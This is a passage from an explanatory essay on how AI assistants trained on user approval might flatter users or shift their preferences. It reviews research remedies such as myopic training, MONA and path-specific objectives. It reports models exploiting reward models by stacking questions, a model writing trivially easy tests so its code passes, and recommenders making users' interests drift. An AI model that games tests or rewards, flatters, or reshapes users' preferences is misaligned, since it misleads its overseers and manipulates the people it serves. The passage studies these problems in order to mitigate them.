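The choice of remedy depends on whether the assistant is flattering the user or changing what she wants. If it tells Petra that her accounts are fine when they aren't, she will be annoyed when the auditor finds the mistake, and her later judgment can correct the reward. If it has made her want reassurance more than accuracy, she may later approve of what it did. Researchers could distinguish the two cases by having users rate a fixed set of answers over time, as in a trial of the full loop, because an induced shift would change those ratings and flattery alone would not.

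Simulated users are poor substitutes in such a test, because any change would partly reflect the tendencies of the model that plays them. The choice of simulator can also affect what an assistant learns. In *UserProxyBench* (2026), the same assistant made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions in successful tasks, for the same reward, when simulated users gave away too much information. Training on those conversations would reinforce asking fewer questions.

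Slow influence over many conversations has been even harder to study. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training was unstable and produced no clear increase in harm compared with one or two steps. Better methods might produce one. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a model through whole conversations with simulated users. Its reward kept rising while its performance on a separate benchmark first improved and then declined. The model learned to exploit the reward model with tricks such as stacking several questions in one reply, which also appeared in single-reply training. Adding new penalties as such patterns emerged helped. But developers can penalize only patterns that a person or an automated system has noticed, and influence on a person's preferences is less obvious in a single reply.

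### Training that looks only one step ahead

One proposed remedy is myopic training. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) found that this can fail without the developer noticing. In one test, a program plays a cooperation game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward in the present round and raises it in the next, so a program that counts only the present round should never cooperate.

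Ordinary myopic learners usually behaved as expected. The researchers then trained several programs at once and periodically replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Some programs then cooperated, because the selection favoured those whose earlier moves had raised their later rewards, even though no program took future rewards into account. In a simulated news service, the same kind of selection made users' interests drift earlier and faster. A company that trains its assistants myopically but keeps whichever version has the happiest users after a month could reintroduce the incentive to influence them in the same way.

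Krueger and colleagues tried moving each program between separate groups of users, so that it couldn't benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news service.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine myopic training with an overseer who judges whether an action is likely to be useful later:

training score = immediate reward + overseer's approval

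In Farquhar and colleagues' main example, a language model writes tests for a programming task and then writes code to pass them. Ordinary training over both steps taught it to write tests so simple that almost any code would pass. With MONA, the model got no reward for writing tests that made the second step easier, and it received less measured reward overall but wrote better code. In Petra's case, an overseer could approve a course of lessons because it looked useful, and the assistant would get no reward for making her easier to please next month. The incentive could return if the overseer waited to see how satisfied she was, since the researchers found that basing approval on outcomes can bring the problem back.

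None of their three experiments involved people whose preferences could change. They also say that MONA can't fix sycophancy, which can earn reward within a single reply and accounts for much of what the language-model experiments found. They don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because it may reduce performance. *UserRL* (2025) suggests why developers might resist it. In training with simulated users, scoring whole conversations worked better than crediting each turn separately.

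### Objectives that ignore influence on the user

A system could also plan ahead without being rewarded for changing people. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives the example of a robot hurrying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. The paper's agent calculates its reward as if the person would stay on the path whatever it did. Pushing then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long way. But if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way.

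In an assistant, Petra's preferences would take the place of the person on the path. As with the natural-shifts objective, the assistant would score its future answers by the preferences she would have had under some default policy, but starting from the ones she has now. It would therefore adapt to changes in her preferences that had already happened, but would gain nothing from causing further changes.

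The researchers tested the path-specific objective in a version of Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service with ten types of user and ten topics. Users' interests drifted less, recommendations stayed about as accurate, and training took less than 15% longer. Moving recommenders between groups of users slowed the drift at first but increased it later. The path-specific objective didn't stop the drift, because users in this simulation always become more interested in what they see, so even random recommendations changed them somewhat.

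As with the penalty, a developer needs a model of how people would have changed under the default policy. Experiments alone can't provide such a model for effects that take more than one step. Farquhar and colleagues also stress that their approach is safe only if unintended side effects are unlikely to be harmful. They call this condition stability and consider it hard to prove.

The penalty discourages any departure from its baselines, including changes in Petra caused by a good explanation. A path-specific objective lets the explanation change her, as long as the assistant would have chosen it without any incentive to change her. Krueger and colleagues often prefer this, because they don't want to prevent people from changing their minds in response to good arguments or evidence. But it also permits harmful side effects. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, the content that most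 interests someone now would also radicalize them. A recommender with no incentive to change that person would still show it.
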